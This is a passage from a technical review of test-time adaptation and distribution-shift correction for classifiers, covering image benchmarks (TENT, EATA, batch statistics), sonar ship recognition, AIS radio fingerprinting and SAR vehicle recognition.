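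Those clips must be independent, but consecutive clips of one ship are correlated. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat a correlated batch as a smaller independent one, dividing its size by 1 + 4√r/(1 − √r), where r, between 0 and 1, limits how slowly the dependence between inputs fades. At r = 0.25, a batch of 100 clips counts as only 20 independent clips.

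### Correcting a changed class mix

If the class mix is the only thing that has changed, a sensor can estimate the new mix without labels. Suppose a recogniser calls 80 per cent of tankers "tanker" and also 10 per cent of cargo ships. In the field it gives the answer "tanker" for 52 per cent of clips. If q is the true share of tankers, then

0.80q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.52, so q = (0.52 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.60

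For more classes, engineers record the recogniser's error rates in a confusion matrix C, where each column shows how often it gives each answer for one true class. The new mix of classes is then C⁻¹ times the mix of answers, as *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) sets out. The sensor can multiply each class probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its training share, then rescale the results to sum to one.

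*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proved that the estimate converges to the true mix as data accumulate, under three assumptions. Each class must produce the same distribution of inputs in the field as in training, every class in the field must have appeared in training, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) identifies the last assumption as the condition for the data to determine the mix.

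The recogniser does not have to be accurate, but a poor one magnifies sampling errors. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share of ships classified as tankers becomes an error of 1.4 points in q. If the recogniser classified 50 per cent of tankers and 40 per cent of cargo ships as tankers, the same error would become ten points.

Lipton and colleagues motivate the method with a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1 per cent of patients had the disease. In January it diagnoses pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients. The true rate is probably higher, because the detector learned to treat the disease as rare whenever an X-ray was unclear.

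A sensor can check the second and third assumptions only in part. The confusion matrix is available before deployment, but if submarines were absent from training, the sensor will count a submarine as some other type of vessel. The first assumption fails whenever the equipment changes. For example, if a new hydrophone is fitted, the recogniser might label 90 per cent of tankers and 30 per cent of cargo ships as "tanker". With equal numbers of both, 60 per cent of the labels would be "tanker", and the old confusion matrix would give a tanker share of 71 per cent, so the sensor would correct for tankers that aren't there.

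The guarantee for gradual self-training therefore holds only if the class mix stays fixed, and the one for class-mix correction holds only if the sensor does not change. Both the class mix and the sensor may change once a sonar is deployed.

### Assumptions from physics

Supporters of adaptation can accept all these theorems and reply that real sensors come with plenty of extra knowledge. Ben-David and colleagues write that adaptation clearly works in practice. They ask for assumptions that an expert in the field could understand and judge, and sensor engineers can supply several.

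Some assumptions are based on how the equipment behaves. A replacement hydrophone changes the sound of every ship by the same curve, which rules out most other explanations for a shift. Sensors age slowly, and Kumar and colleagues cite this as an example of the gradual change their method needs. Other assumptions are based on cause and effect, as when Lipton and colleagues argue that a constant p(x|y) is reasonable in recognition tasks because objects cause the sensor's readings.

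Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found settings in which unlabelled data from the new conditions provably help and can replace most of the labelled data. They also showed that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

The reply is convincing for equipment and partly convincing for the water, because engineers can calibrate or measure them. It is weaker for targets, because a captain can change speed or a navy can make its submarines quieter, deliberately changing p(x|y) without warning. Engineers cannot predict the new sound from physics, and military users often need the right answer most in these cases.

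Physical assumptions also do not guarantee that a particular update rule works for a deep network. Zhou and colleagues examined how quickly a model recovers after a shift if it follows an unlabelled objective such as confidence. Their answer depends on the alignment α, which describes how well the update that improves this objective agrees with the update that would reduce the true error. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of batches needed for recovery is proportional to

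1/(B α² ε)

where B is the batch size after the reduction for correlated inputs and ε is the excess error that the user accepts. Half the alignment means four times the recovery time. If the two updates also disagree systematically, an error remains that no amount of time removes. In their tests on image collections, the alignment was positive in standard conditions but turned negative when inputs were strongly correlated, and the adapting model collapsed. A deployed sensor cannot measure α, because the true error requires labels.

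Niu and colleagues conclude from their survey that existing theory gives no universal guarantee for test-time adaptation, only results for particular objectives, update rules and data streams. These results can favor different methods. Kumar and colleagues found definite pseudo-labels essential, but another analysis in the survey describes a simple two-class problem in which they can fail and softer ones succeed.

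These results leave large gaps for deep networks. The exponential bound covers only linear classifiers. The linear bound also covers neural networks, but it assumes that each round of training finds the best possible fit to the pseudo-labels, which training does not guarantee. Zhou and colleagues assume that the unlabelled objective is bowl-shaped near the source model and that the parameters stay in that region, and they say these conditions are unlikely to hold further away. None of these results shows that a trained network keeps ship types in separate clusters when the hydrophone or the water changes.

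## Benchmark experiments: image recognisers that adapt as they run

Researchers have tested adaptation in trained deep networks mostly on photographs. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, such as ships, trucks and birds, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are altered copies of the two datasets' test images, with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. Researchers run a frozen model and an adapting copy on the same altered pictures and compare how many each classifies correctly.

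### Replacing the stored statistics

An image network contains many channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a texture. Batch normalisation, a common component of these networks, keeps the values in each channel within a standard range. It converts a value x into

x̄ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network then computes γx̄ + β, using a scale γ and a shift β that it learned for that channel in training.

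A frozen model uses the μ and σ² recorded during training. The simplest adaptation method computes them from the current batch instead:

1. Run the batch as far as the first normalisation layer and compute each channel's mean and variance over all the images.
2. Normalise the channel with these values.
3. Continue to the next normalisation layer and repeat, up to the final answer.

Normalising with the current batch's statistics instead of those stored from training needs no labels and leaves every learned parameter unchanged. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog changes these to 1 and 0.5. The stored statistics would convert a value of 1.5 to −0.5, as if the pattern were weaker than average. The batch statistics would convert it to the correct +1, one standard deviation above the new mean.

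Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50, a widely used network. Accuracy rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent when they computed the statistics from all images with the same corruption. For small batches, they blended the new mean μ_t with the stored mean μ_s:

μ = (N μ_s + n μ_t)/(N + n)

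Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N is the number of images the stored statistics count as. They blended the variances in the same way. With batches of eight images, accuracy still reached 48.6 per cent. Without blending, the method needed batches of about eight images to beat the frozen model and gained little from batches larger than 32.

The method works only if the images in a batch share the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, the error barely fell, from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) computed the statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for later batches. This worked almost as well as recomputing them for each batch. A sensor could therefore measure a lasting change once and keep the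 correction.

More training data can make the correction unnecessary. Schneider and colleagues also tested networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. A smaller network gained almost nothing from batch statistics, and the largest did slightly worse with them. Sonar engineers have no collection of recordings that large.

### TENT: making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second adjustment, which lowers the entropy of the network's predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

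H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. With ten classes, a confident prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has an entropy of 0.50. An uncertain prediction of 0.28 for one class and 0.08 for each of the others has an entropy of 2.17, close to the maximum of ln 10, or 2.30. On corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often correct, which is the reason for using entropy in place of labels.

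For each batch, TENT works as follows:

1. Normalise every channel with the batch's own statistics.
2. Output the predictions for this batch.
3. Compute the average entropy H of these predictions.
4. Calculate how H depends on each scale γ and shift β, and move them a small step in the direction that lowers it: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β, where η is the step size.
5. Use the new values for the next batch.

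The scales and shifts make up less than one per cent of the network's parameters. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adjusting all the parameters never beat the frozen model, and adjusting only the last layer could help at first but then made accuracy worse.

On ImageNet-C, batch statistics alone gave an error of 49.9 per cent, and TENT reduced it to 44.0 per cent. But entropy measures only the network's confidence. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.91, the entropy is still 0.50, and lowering it makes the network more confident in its mistake. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and ran it on photographs of house numbers. The frozen model was wrong 71.3 per cent of the time, and TENT raised this to 79.8 per cent.

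### EATA: choosing which images to learn from

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that TENT did worse when it learned from the most uncertain images. Their method, EATA, keeps TENT's update but adds two filters and a penalty.

The first filter removes unreliable images. EATA learns from an image only if its entropy E is below E₀ = 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes, and weights it by exp(E₀ − E). For ten classes the limit is 0.92. The confident prediction above therefore passes, with a weight of about 1.5, and the uncertain one does not. However, a prediction split evenly between two classes also passes, with an entropy of 0.69, and so does any confident mistake.

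The second filter removes redundant images. EATA keeps a running average of the predictions it has learned from. It skips an image if the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely proportions match) between the prediction for that image and this average is above a set threshold.

The penalty is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns from new data. EATA adds this term to the quantity that it minimises:

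λ Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i is an adjustable parameter, θ_i⁰ is its value in the source model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight ω_i is large if small changes in θ_i strongly affect the source model's loss on ordinary images. Niu and colleagues estimated these weights from 2,000 unlabelled images, using the source model's predictions as pseudo-labels.

On ImageNet-C, EATA learned from only about half the images but made fewer errors than TENT on all 15 corruptions. The difference was larger when all 15 were mixed at the highest severity. In that test, the frozen model classified 18.0 per cent of images correctly, TENT 2.3 per cent and EATA 26.6 per cent.

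### Gains and losses in 75 conditions

Average results can hide conditions in which adaptation does harm. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) therefore compares the three methods in each of the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, using 10,000 images per condition. Each method started every condition with a fresh copy of the same source model, trained only on clean images, and processed the same batches of 200. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 15 corruption types.

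| Severity | Frozen model | Batch statistics | TENT | EATA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |

The mean gain over all conditions was 12.2 percentage points for batch statistics, 13.3 for TENT and 12.3 for EATA, so most of TENT's benefit comes from the new statistics, not from lowering the entropy. TENT's small lead on this benchmark is probably real, because it had the highest average at every severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha do not consider the ranking established, because the methods' confidence intervals overlap. But every method was tested under the same conditions, and the intervals mainly reflect differences between those conditions.

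The gains depended heavily on the type of corruption, averaging 26 to 28 points for noise, 14 to 15 for blur, 7 to 8 for digital effects such as compression, and about 5 for weather. The hardest condition was impulse noise at the highest severity, where the frozen model classified 27.1 per cent of images correctly. Batch statistics raised this to 63.7 per cent and TENT to 67.0 per cent. TENT can help even when the new statistics leave most predictions wrong. On ImageNet-C images with severe Gaussian noise, Niu and colleagues measured an error rate of 84.5 per cent with batch statistics alone and 71.6 per cent with TENT.

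TENT did worse than the frozen model in six of the 75 conditions, and the other two methods in seven. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the frozen model was already at least 90 per cent accurate. At the lowest severity of the brightness corruption, for example, TENT lost 1.1 points and batch statistics lost 0.8. The stored statistics were probably still nearly correct, so replacing them with estimates from 200 images only added error.

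These losses are small, but a sensor may spend most of its time in mild conditions. If adaptation loses one point in good conditions and gains 25 in the worst, it raises the average score when more than about 4 per cent of images come from the worst conditions. That share can't be estimated from the benchmark, which gives every severity equal weight.

EATA's accuracy differed from that of batch statistics by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that EATA's reliability filter can leave too few images to learn from. A more likely cause is the redundancy threshold, which they set to 0.05. Niu and colleagues used that value for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but used 0.4 for CIFAR-10. If the average prediction m is spread evenly over ten classes, its cosine similarity with any prediction is at least 1/√10, or 0.32. This is above the 0.05 threshold, so EATA would reject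 practically every image after the first batch. With the original setting, EATA learned from about 8,150 of every 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images and made slightly fewer errors than TENT. The new result is therefore weak evidence against EATA, but it shows how one wrong setting can switch off adaptation without an obvious failure.

Batch size also mattered. For six of the corruptions, at severities 3 and 5, Guha Majumdar and Saha measured the following average accuracies.

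| Images per batch | Frozen model | Batch statistics | TENT | EATA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 68.5 | 82.3 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| 128 | 68.5 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| 512 | 68.5 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.8 |

Larger batches helped batch statistics and EATA in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity. TENT improved steadily with batch size in only five, and in the other seven it peaked at batches of 128 images. This may be because larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates. Splitting 10,000 images into batches of 32 gives 313 updates, while batches of 512 give only 20. The experiment did not vary the number of updates separately, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

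A large batch also takes time to collect. A sonar that cuts sound into five-second clips needs almost 17 minutes to fill a batch of 200. To avoid this delay, Niu and colleagues tried processing each new image together with the most recent ones. On ImageNet-C images with severe noise, the frozen model was 2.2 per cent accurate, and adapting to one image at a time reduced this to 0.1 per cent. With a window of 32 earlier images, TENT reached 28.1 per cent and EATA without its penalty reached 30.8 per cent.

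### When answers are due on time

Most benchmarks supply the next batch only after a model has finished adapting, but a working sensor keeps receiving data. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured how much this difference matters for nine adaptation methods. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with batches of 64 images and a desktop graphics card.

The frozen model took 38.7 milliseconds per batch. TENT output its predictions after 41 milliseconds, but then needed another 56 to update its parameters before it could start the next batch. *Tempora* has three measures of the harm such delays cause.

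The first applies when data arrive at a fixed rate. The computer can hold one waiting batch, and a newer batch replaces it if the model is still busy. A lost batch scores zero, so

utility = share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches

Sreeram and colleagues obtained the following results, in per cent, when a new batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, just enough time for the frozen model to process each one.

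| Method | Accuracy on processed batches | Share processed | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 18.2 | 100.0 | 18.2 |
| Batch statistics | 31.7 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
| TENT | 40.3 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| EATA without its penalty | 45.6 | 41.0 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 46.0 | 25.1 | 11.5 |

TENT was more than twice as accurate as the frozen model on the batches it processed, yet it gave fewer correct answers overall. To match the frozen model's total, it would have needed an accuracy of 44 per cent (18.2/0.412). CMF, a more elaborate method that smooths its parameter changes, had the highest accuracy in the table but the lowest utility. For the brightness corruption, where the frozen model was already 59 per cent accurate, TENT would have needed an accuracy of 143 per cent, which is impossible. When batches arrived half as often, TENT's average utility rose to 34.9 per cent and exceeded that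 of batch statistics.

The second measure applies when a late answer is still worth something. It multiplies the accuracy on each batch by

κ = 1/(1 + d/(T − λ))

where λ is the frozen model's normal time (39.9 milliseconds), d is the extra delay, and T is the response time at which an answer loses half its value. For T = 50 milliseconds, TENT's accuracy of 42.9 per cent was worth only 6.5 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for the frozen model. For T = 200 milliseconds, it was worth 31.6 per cent.

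The third measure limits the total extra computing time, as a battery might. The model adapts until the budget runs out, then continues without further updates. Utility is the average accuracy over both phases. With a budget of one second, TENT adapted to 18 of 781 batches, after which its accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. With eight seconds, its utility was 40.6 per cent.

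Sreeram and colleagues attribute this collapse to the statistics that the model used after it stopped adapting. TENT had discarded the source model's statistics, and its running averages of the new ones were not yet accurate enough. The cause seems more likely to be the way the software built up the averages than a shortage of images, since 18 batches contain 1,152 images and Schneider and colleagues needed only about 32. SHOT-IM, which kept the source model's statistics, maintained 32.2 per cent accuracy after it stopped adapting. Designers who plan to pause adaptation therefore need to test the paused model too.

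Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method for ten of the 15 corruptions, but it did worse than the frozen model in 79 of 240 combinations of corruption and time limit. These rankings depend on the hardware and on how much a missed answer matters. A sonar with a new clip every five seconds could easily spare 56 milliseconds, while a camera system that handles dozens of video streams might not. A second processor could run a frozen copy of the model to provide answers while the first one adapts, but this would require more power and equipment.

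### From altered photographs to real sensors

In these experiments the researchers choose the shift, know every correct answer and give the same images to the frozen and adapting models, so any difference in accuracy comes from the adaptation. The results are strong evidence that new statistics can correct a shift that affects every image in a batch in the same way.

The evidence is weaker for changes that nobody programmed. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of the same classes, collected in much the same way as the originals. Models make more errors on it, but no single change such as fog explains them. Nado and colleagues found that renormalising with batch statistics reduced accuracy on it from 62.0 to 58.3 per cent, and Wang and colleagues found that TENT did not help either. A sonar that encounters new ships of known types in familiar water has a similar problem, and these results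 give little reason to expect renormalising to solve it.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced 202,000 images made from 2,000 originals under different lighting and camera settings, and reports that existing digital alterations do not cover the resulting changes in the images. On photographs of this kind, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) found that choosing suitable camera settings worked better than adapting the model with methods such as TENT. If a sensor's settings are adjustable, it may be better to change them first, because a network cannot recover detail lost to overexposure.

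The standard tests also shuffle the images, so each batch contains many classes, whereas a sonar batch can contain just one ship. When Zhou and colleagues made consecutive images strongly related, TENT went from improving accuracy on all 15 corruptions to improving it on none, and accuracy fell by 12.65 per cent.

Finally, every image in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C belongs to a class that the network was trained to recognise, so one of the available answers is always correct. A deployed sensor may encounter a vessel that fits none of its classes, and lowering the entropy can then make the network more confident in a false identification. The accuracy scores in these experiments do not measure that error.

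## Experiments on sonar, radio and radar recordings

Hu and colleagues tested adaptation on recorded ship noise. The clips arrived one ship at a time and included ships of types that the classifier had never learned. The photograph benchmarks leave out both complications.

### Ships in the order they passed

Most of the sound came from DeepShip, which holds 609 recordings of cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. Hu and colleagues assigned each whole recording to training, calibration or testing. They trained the classifier on three ship types and tested it on all four, repeating this with each type as the unknown one. They also mixed in 72 clips of pure background noise from ShipsEar, another public collection.

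The 3,769 test clips arrived in batches of 16, each covering 80 seconds of sound, and passed through seven scenes:

1. The original recordings.
2. A simulated hydrophone, A, with its own frequency response.
3. Added noise, with the ship 5 decibels stronger than the noise.
4. A different hydrophone, B, with weaker noise.
5. An echo 4 milliseconds after the direct sound, with the low frequencies weakened.
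6. A third hydrophone, C, with a more uneven response and faint noise.
7. Hydrophone A again.

Three adaptive methods, one of them based on TENT, reached a closed-set accuracy of 71.6 to 72.1 per cent when the clips were shuffled within each scene, compared with 68.8 per cent for the frozen model. Closed-set accuracy counts only clips of known ship types and ignores rejection. When the same clips were in recording order, the adaptive methods fell to between 41.2 and 42.6 per cent. The frozen model stayed at 68.8 per cent because it processes each clip separately.

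### Why a single ship defeats batch statistics

Suppose one channel of the network averages 3 for tankers and 1 for cargo ships. The stored mean is 2, so subtracting it puts tankers at +1 and cargo ships at −1, with the boundary at 0. A new hydrophone adds 0.5 to every value. Subtracting the batch mean instead of the stored mean gives the following results.

| Clips in the batch | Batch mean | Tankers | Cargo ships |
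| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 tanker, 8 cargo | 2.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 16 from one tanker | 3.5 | 0 | none present |
| 16 from one cargo ship | 1.5 | none present | 0 |

In the mixed batch, the subtraction removes exactly the hydrophone's 0.5. In the other two batches, it also removes the ship's own signature, so both ships end up on the boundary. The frozen model would have put the tanker at +1.5 and the cargo ship at −0.5, both on the correct side.

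Batch normalisation makes this worse because it also divides by the standard deviation, which is small when all the clips come from one ship. If a tanker's clips have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a clip with a value of 3.7 becomes +1, the value of a typical tanker, and one at 3.3 becomes −1, the value of a typical cargo ship. The classification then depends on small random differences between clips.

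Hu and colleagues also ran a version of TENT that kept the stored statistics and used the latest 20 batches to separate known clips from unknown ones. Its accuracy on clips in recording order was 69.2 per cent, which supports this explanation. Without batch statistics, however, TENT gained only 0.4 points over the frozen model.

### A method that keeps its encoders frozen

The method that Hu and colleagues propose never changes the encoders, the networks that turn spectrograms into features. For each batch it takes these steps:

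1. Correct the spectrum with a running estimate of the hydrophone's response.
2. Compute the rejection scores with one of two frozen detectors, chosen according to how far recent scores have shifted.
3. Smooth the scores and class probabilities within each recording, giving each new clip a weight of 20 per cent. A sudden change in the features or spectrum marks the start of a new recording.
4. Reject each clip or name its type.
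5. Update the spectral correction, the rejection threshold and a small separate classifier for the next batch.

The correction can only take shapes that physics suggests. Eight smooth curves account for 96 per cent of the average change caused by the simulated hydrophones, but only 8 per cent of the change caused by the echo, which strengthens and weakens frequencies at regular intervals. Adding curves with that regular pattern raised the figure for the echo to 89 per cent.

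The main measure is the H-score, which combines the share A of known clips that a method accepts and classifies correctly with the share R of unknown clips that it rejects:

H = 2AR/(A + R)

The table also covers a second test, in which Hu and colleagues trained on all four ship types in DeepShip and tested on ShipsEar, which contains different ships recorded in different waters with different equipment. GOLD is an adaptive method that limits its updates to a few directions in parameter space.

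| Method | DeepShip, in order | DeepShip, shuffled | ShipsEar, in order | ShipsEar, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model, fixed threshold | 26.2 | 26.2 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| TENT variant | 32.8 | 45.2 | 22.6 | 25.8 |
| TENT variant, stored statistics | 46.5 | 46.3 | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| GOLD variant, stored statistics | 42.6 | 43.7 | 37.2 | 38.4 |
| New method | 60.2 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 53.3 |

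The frozen model scores low partly because its threshold was too high to reject most unknown clips. If the model rejected 45 per cent of all clips at random, it would accept and correctly classify 0.55 × 68.8, or 38 per cent, of the known ones, for an H-score of 41. With clips in recording order, the rival methods score 43 and 47, little better than random rejection, while the new method clearly beats it.

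Much of the full method's advantage over a basic frozen model comes from better training. Averaged over three test streams, the frozen model scored 28.9 and the full method 57.2. About 15 points of the 28-point difference came from additional frozen encoders and audio models, and about 13 from processing and adaptation during use. Introducing the smoothing, the moving threshold and limited classifier updates together added 10.7 of those 13 points. Some of that gain may come from rejecting more clips, because the fixed threshold allowed for rejecting only 5 per cent of known calibration clips. The spectral correction added 1.4 points, and updating the whole separate classifier added 0.6.

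The separate classifier learns from its own predictions, so its share of the vote needs to stay small. In an earlier version of the method, giving it half the vote lowered the H-score from 54.0 to 50.8, because the classifier drifted towards whichever type of ship was passing.

### The errors that remain

On DeepShip, with clips in recording order, the full method rejects 32.0 per cent of known clips and accepts 38.8 per cent of unknown ones. Given the mix of clips in this test, about one in six accepted clips is background noise or a ship of an unknown type, mislabelled as a known type. On ShipsEar, the method rejects 26.5 per cent of known clips and accepts 42.3 per cent of unknown ones.

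On DeepShip, background noise was easier to reject than unseen ship types, with an AUROC of 97.8 per cent compared with 66.6 per cent. The AUROC is the probability that a random unknown clip gets a higher rejection score than a random known one, so 50 per cent is chance. The scores for known and unseen ship types overlap so much that no threshold can separate them reliably.

The limits on the threshold can also fail on new data. Hu and colleagues applied the method to vibration recordings of machine bearings, where it scored 65.7, below the frozen model's 74.7. The scores of known bearings had risen past the threshold's upper limit, and the method rejected many of those bearings. Letting the limit rise with the scores raised the result to 78.6, but Hu and colleagues made that change for this dataset, and an unattended sensor would need the right limit in advance.

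Each model was trained only once, so small differences between versions mean little. The gap between recording order and shuffled order is too large for variation between training runs to explain.

### Recognising ships by their transmitters

Ships broadcast identity numbers by radio. Anyone can transmit a false number, but small flaws in a transmitter's electronics leave a pattern in its signal, called a radio fingerprint. For *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) recorded broadcasts in the Istanbul Strait over 13 days with one receiver. In their longest test, they trained a network on 35 enrolled vessels, whose fingerprints the system stores, and then froze the network.

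For each transmission, the detector measures the distance to the ten most similar stored fingerprints. It then finds p, the share of genuine calibration transmissions that were even further away, and updates a running total g:

g_new = max(0, g_old + ln(0.095/p))

An ordinary transmission with p = 0.5 lowers the total by 1.66, and an unusual one with p = 0.01 raises it by 2.25. If the total passes a threshold within 50 transmissions, the detector reports an unknown transmitter. The AUROC for telling unknown vessels from enrolled ones was as follows.

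| Time since enrolment | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Same session, random split | 98.6% |
| At least half an hour | 96.2% |
| About 5 days | 93.5% |
| At least 10 days | 95.6% |

The rows differ in their vessels and some of their networks, and the five-day result includes only nine enrolled vessels. With the same networks, the AUROC was 96.7 per cent within the first session and 95.6 per cent after ten days or more. Accumulating evidence helped keep the AUROC stable, since single transmissions gave only 89.9 per cent after ten days.

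The threshold became outdated much faster than the ranking. Genuine signals had moved away from their stored fingerprints, so a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms in the first session gave 20.9 per cent ten days later. Abdul Razak and colleagues then reset it using the first quarter of the enrolled vessels' new transmissions, which arrived within 4.7 hours. They chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5 per cent of the 50-transmission runs in that quarter raised an alarm. On later traffic, false alarms averaged 5.3 per cent, and the detector caught 88.8 per cent of runs from unknown vessels. The false alarm rate ranged from 3.0 to 9.2 per cent across five separately trained networks.

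The reset changes only one number, but it requires knowing which transmissions are genuine. The procedure selects them by their claimed identity numbers, which were assumed to be true in these recordings. In service, an impostor transmitting during those hours would raise the threshold and make later impostors harder to detect. Abdul Razak and colleagues suggest using vessels whose identities have been confirmed by a port authority or a visual check, which would provide outside information that a sensor working alone lacks.

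Even 5.3 per cent is a high false alarm rate for continuous use. Ships under way transmit every 2 to 10 seconds, so 50 transmissions take between two and eight minutes. Each genuine ship would cause a false alarm roughly every half-hour to two and a half hours. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unknown runs. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector caught 63.7 per cent of them, even with the threshold chosen on the test data.

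### New receivers and new rooms

A radio fingerprint also contains traces of the receiver. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, trained networks to identify six WiFi transmitters and tested them on receivers absent from training. With ordinary training, accuracy was 59.5 per cent for one pair of training receivers and 77.2 per cent for one set of five. Each extra receiver also added 4,800 training signals, so the gain may not come only from the variety of receivers.

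Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall as days passed. For one set of three training receivers, it was 68.1 per cent on the first day and 71 to 72.5 per cent on three later days. For the set of five, it fell from 77.2 per cent to between 70 and 72 per cent. These networks did not adapt, and they worked in an indoor testbed where the paths between devices changed little.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Structure Anchoring With Capture-Aware Prototype Calibration for Cross-Environment RF Fingerprinting*, adapted a classifier to new conditions, but only at its last step. They trained a network to identify ten WiFi transmitters in two environments and tested it in a third. Without changing the network, they grouped the unlabelled signals by recording session, estimated a prototype of each transmitter within each group, and used the prototypes to adjust the class scores.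 This raised the macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every transmitter equal weight, from 0.881 to 0.910.

Assuming that all ten transmitters were equally common raised the score further, to 0.926. The assumption was correct because the test set contained 2,496 signals from each, but a receiver in use may not pick up each transmitter equally often. In a simulated test with LoRa, a long-range radio standard, the calibration lowered one network's score from 0.960 to 0.781. Changes in training mattered more, as in the sonar study. A plain network of the same type scored 0.683 in the new environment, before Yao and colleagues built the antenna arrangement into its design.

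If engineers can place a known transmitter within range of both the old and the new receiver, they can measure the difference between the receivers directly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a transmitter to train a small network to convert one receiver's signals into the other's (*Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*). Identification was over 90 per cent accurate with strong signals, but only in simulation.

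### Imaging radar: angle, site and sensor

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image. A vehicle's image changes with the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on 40 types of civilian vehicle, always with 230 images per type, and tested them on images taken at other angles.

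| Gap to the nearest training angle | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (one training angle) | 83–89% |
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Dividing the same number of images among more training angles did not improve accuracy. At a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy was 57.9 per cent with one angle and 56.3 per cent with three.

Changing the site reduced accuracy even more. A network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil was 96.8 per cent accurate on other images from those sites, but 22.8 per cent accurate in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Shaya then trained networks on the background alone, with the vehicle blanked out. They identified the vehicle type correctly 75.6 per cent of the time at the training sites and 6.9 per cent elsewhere. Blanking out the background instead raised accuracy at new sites to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the original network's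 errors there. Training a network on about 180,000 radar images first did not improve its accuracy at new sites.

A classifier can fail on images from a new satellite even when its overall accuracy looks reasonable. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on ship images from Sentinel-1, at a resolution of about 20 metres, and tested them on images from GF-3, at about 1.5 metres. One classifier was 64.5 per cent accurate overall because it recognised 99.8 per cent of cargo ships, which made up 64.5 per cent of the test images. It recognised no tankers or fishing vessels, so its average accuracy across the three classes was 33.3 per cent, the same as guessing.

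Experiments on test-time adaptation for imaging radar are hard to find, although these losses are larger than those in the sonar study. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the vehicle images that Shaya used, reports no good method for handling changes of scene and angle. Self-training would start with poor labels here, because a model that misclassifies 77 per cent of images is unlikely to label most of each cluster correctly.

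The radar's viewing angle is known, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the angle of the nearest library entry for each candidate vehicle and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This check matters most when the library covers only some vehicles at the current angle. In one experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and another ten had none within 45 degrees of it. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of the ten types' images to one of the 30 better-covered types.

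### Recordings on both sides of the split

Many published accuracy figures come from randomly dividing clips or images between training and testing. Suppose a ship supplies ten clips, each with an 80 per cent chance of going into training. For any clip used in testing, the chance that the other nine are also all in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The network can therefore almost always rely on recognising the individual ship.

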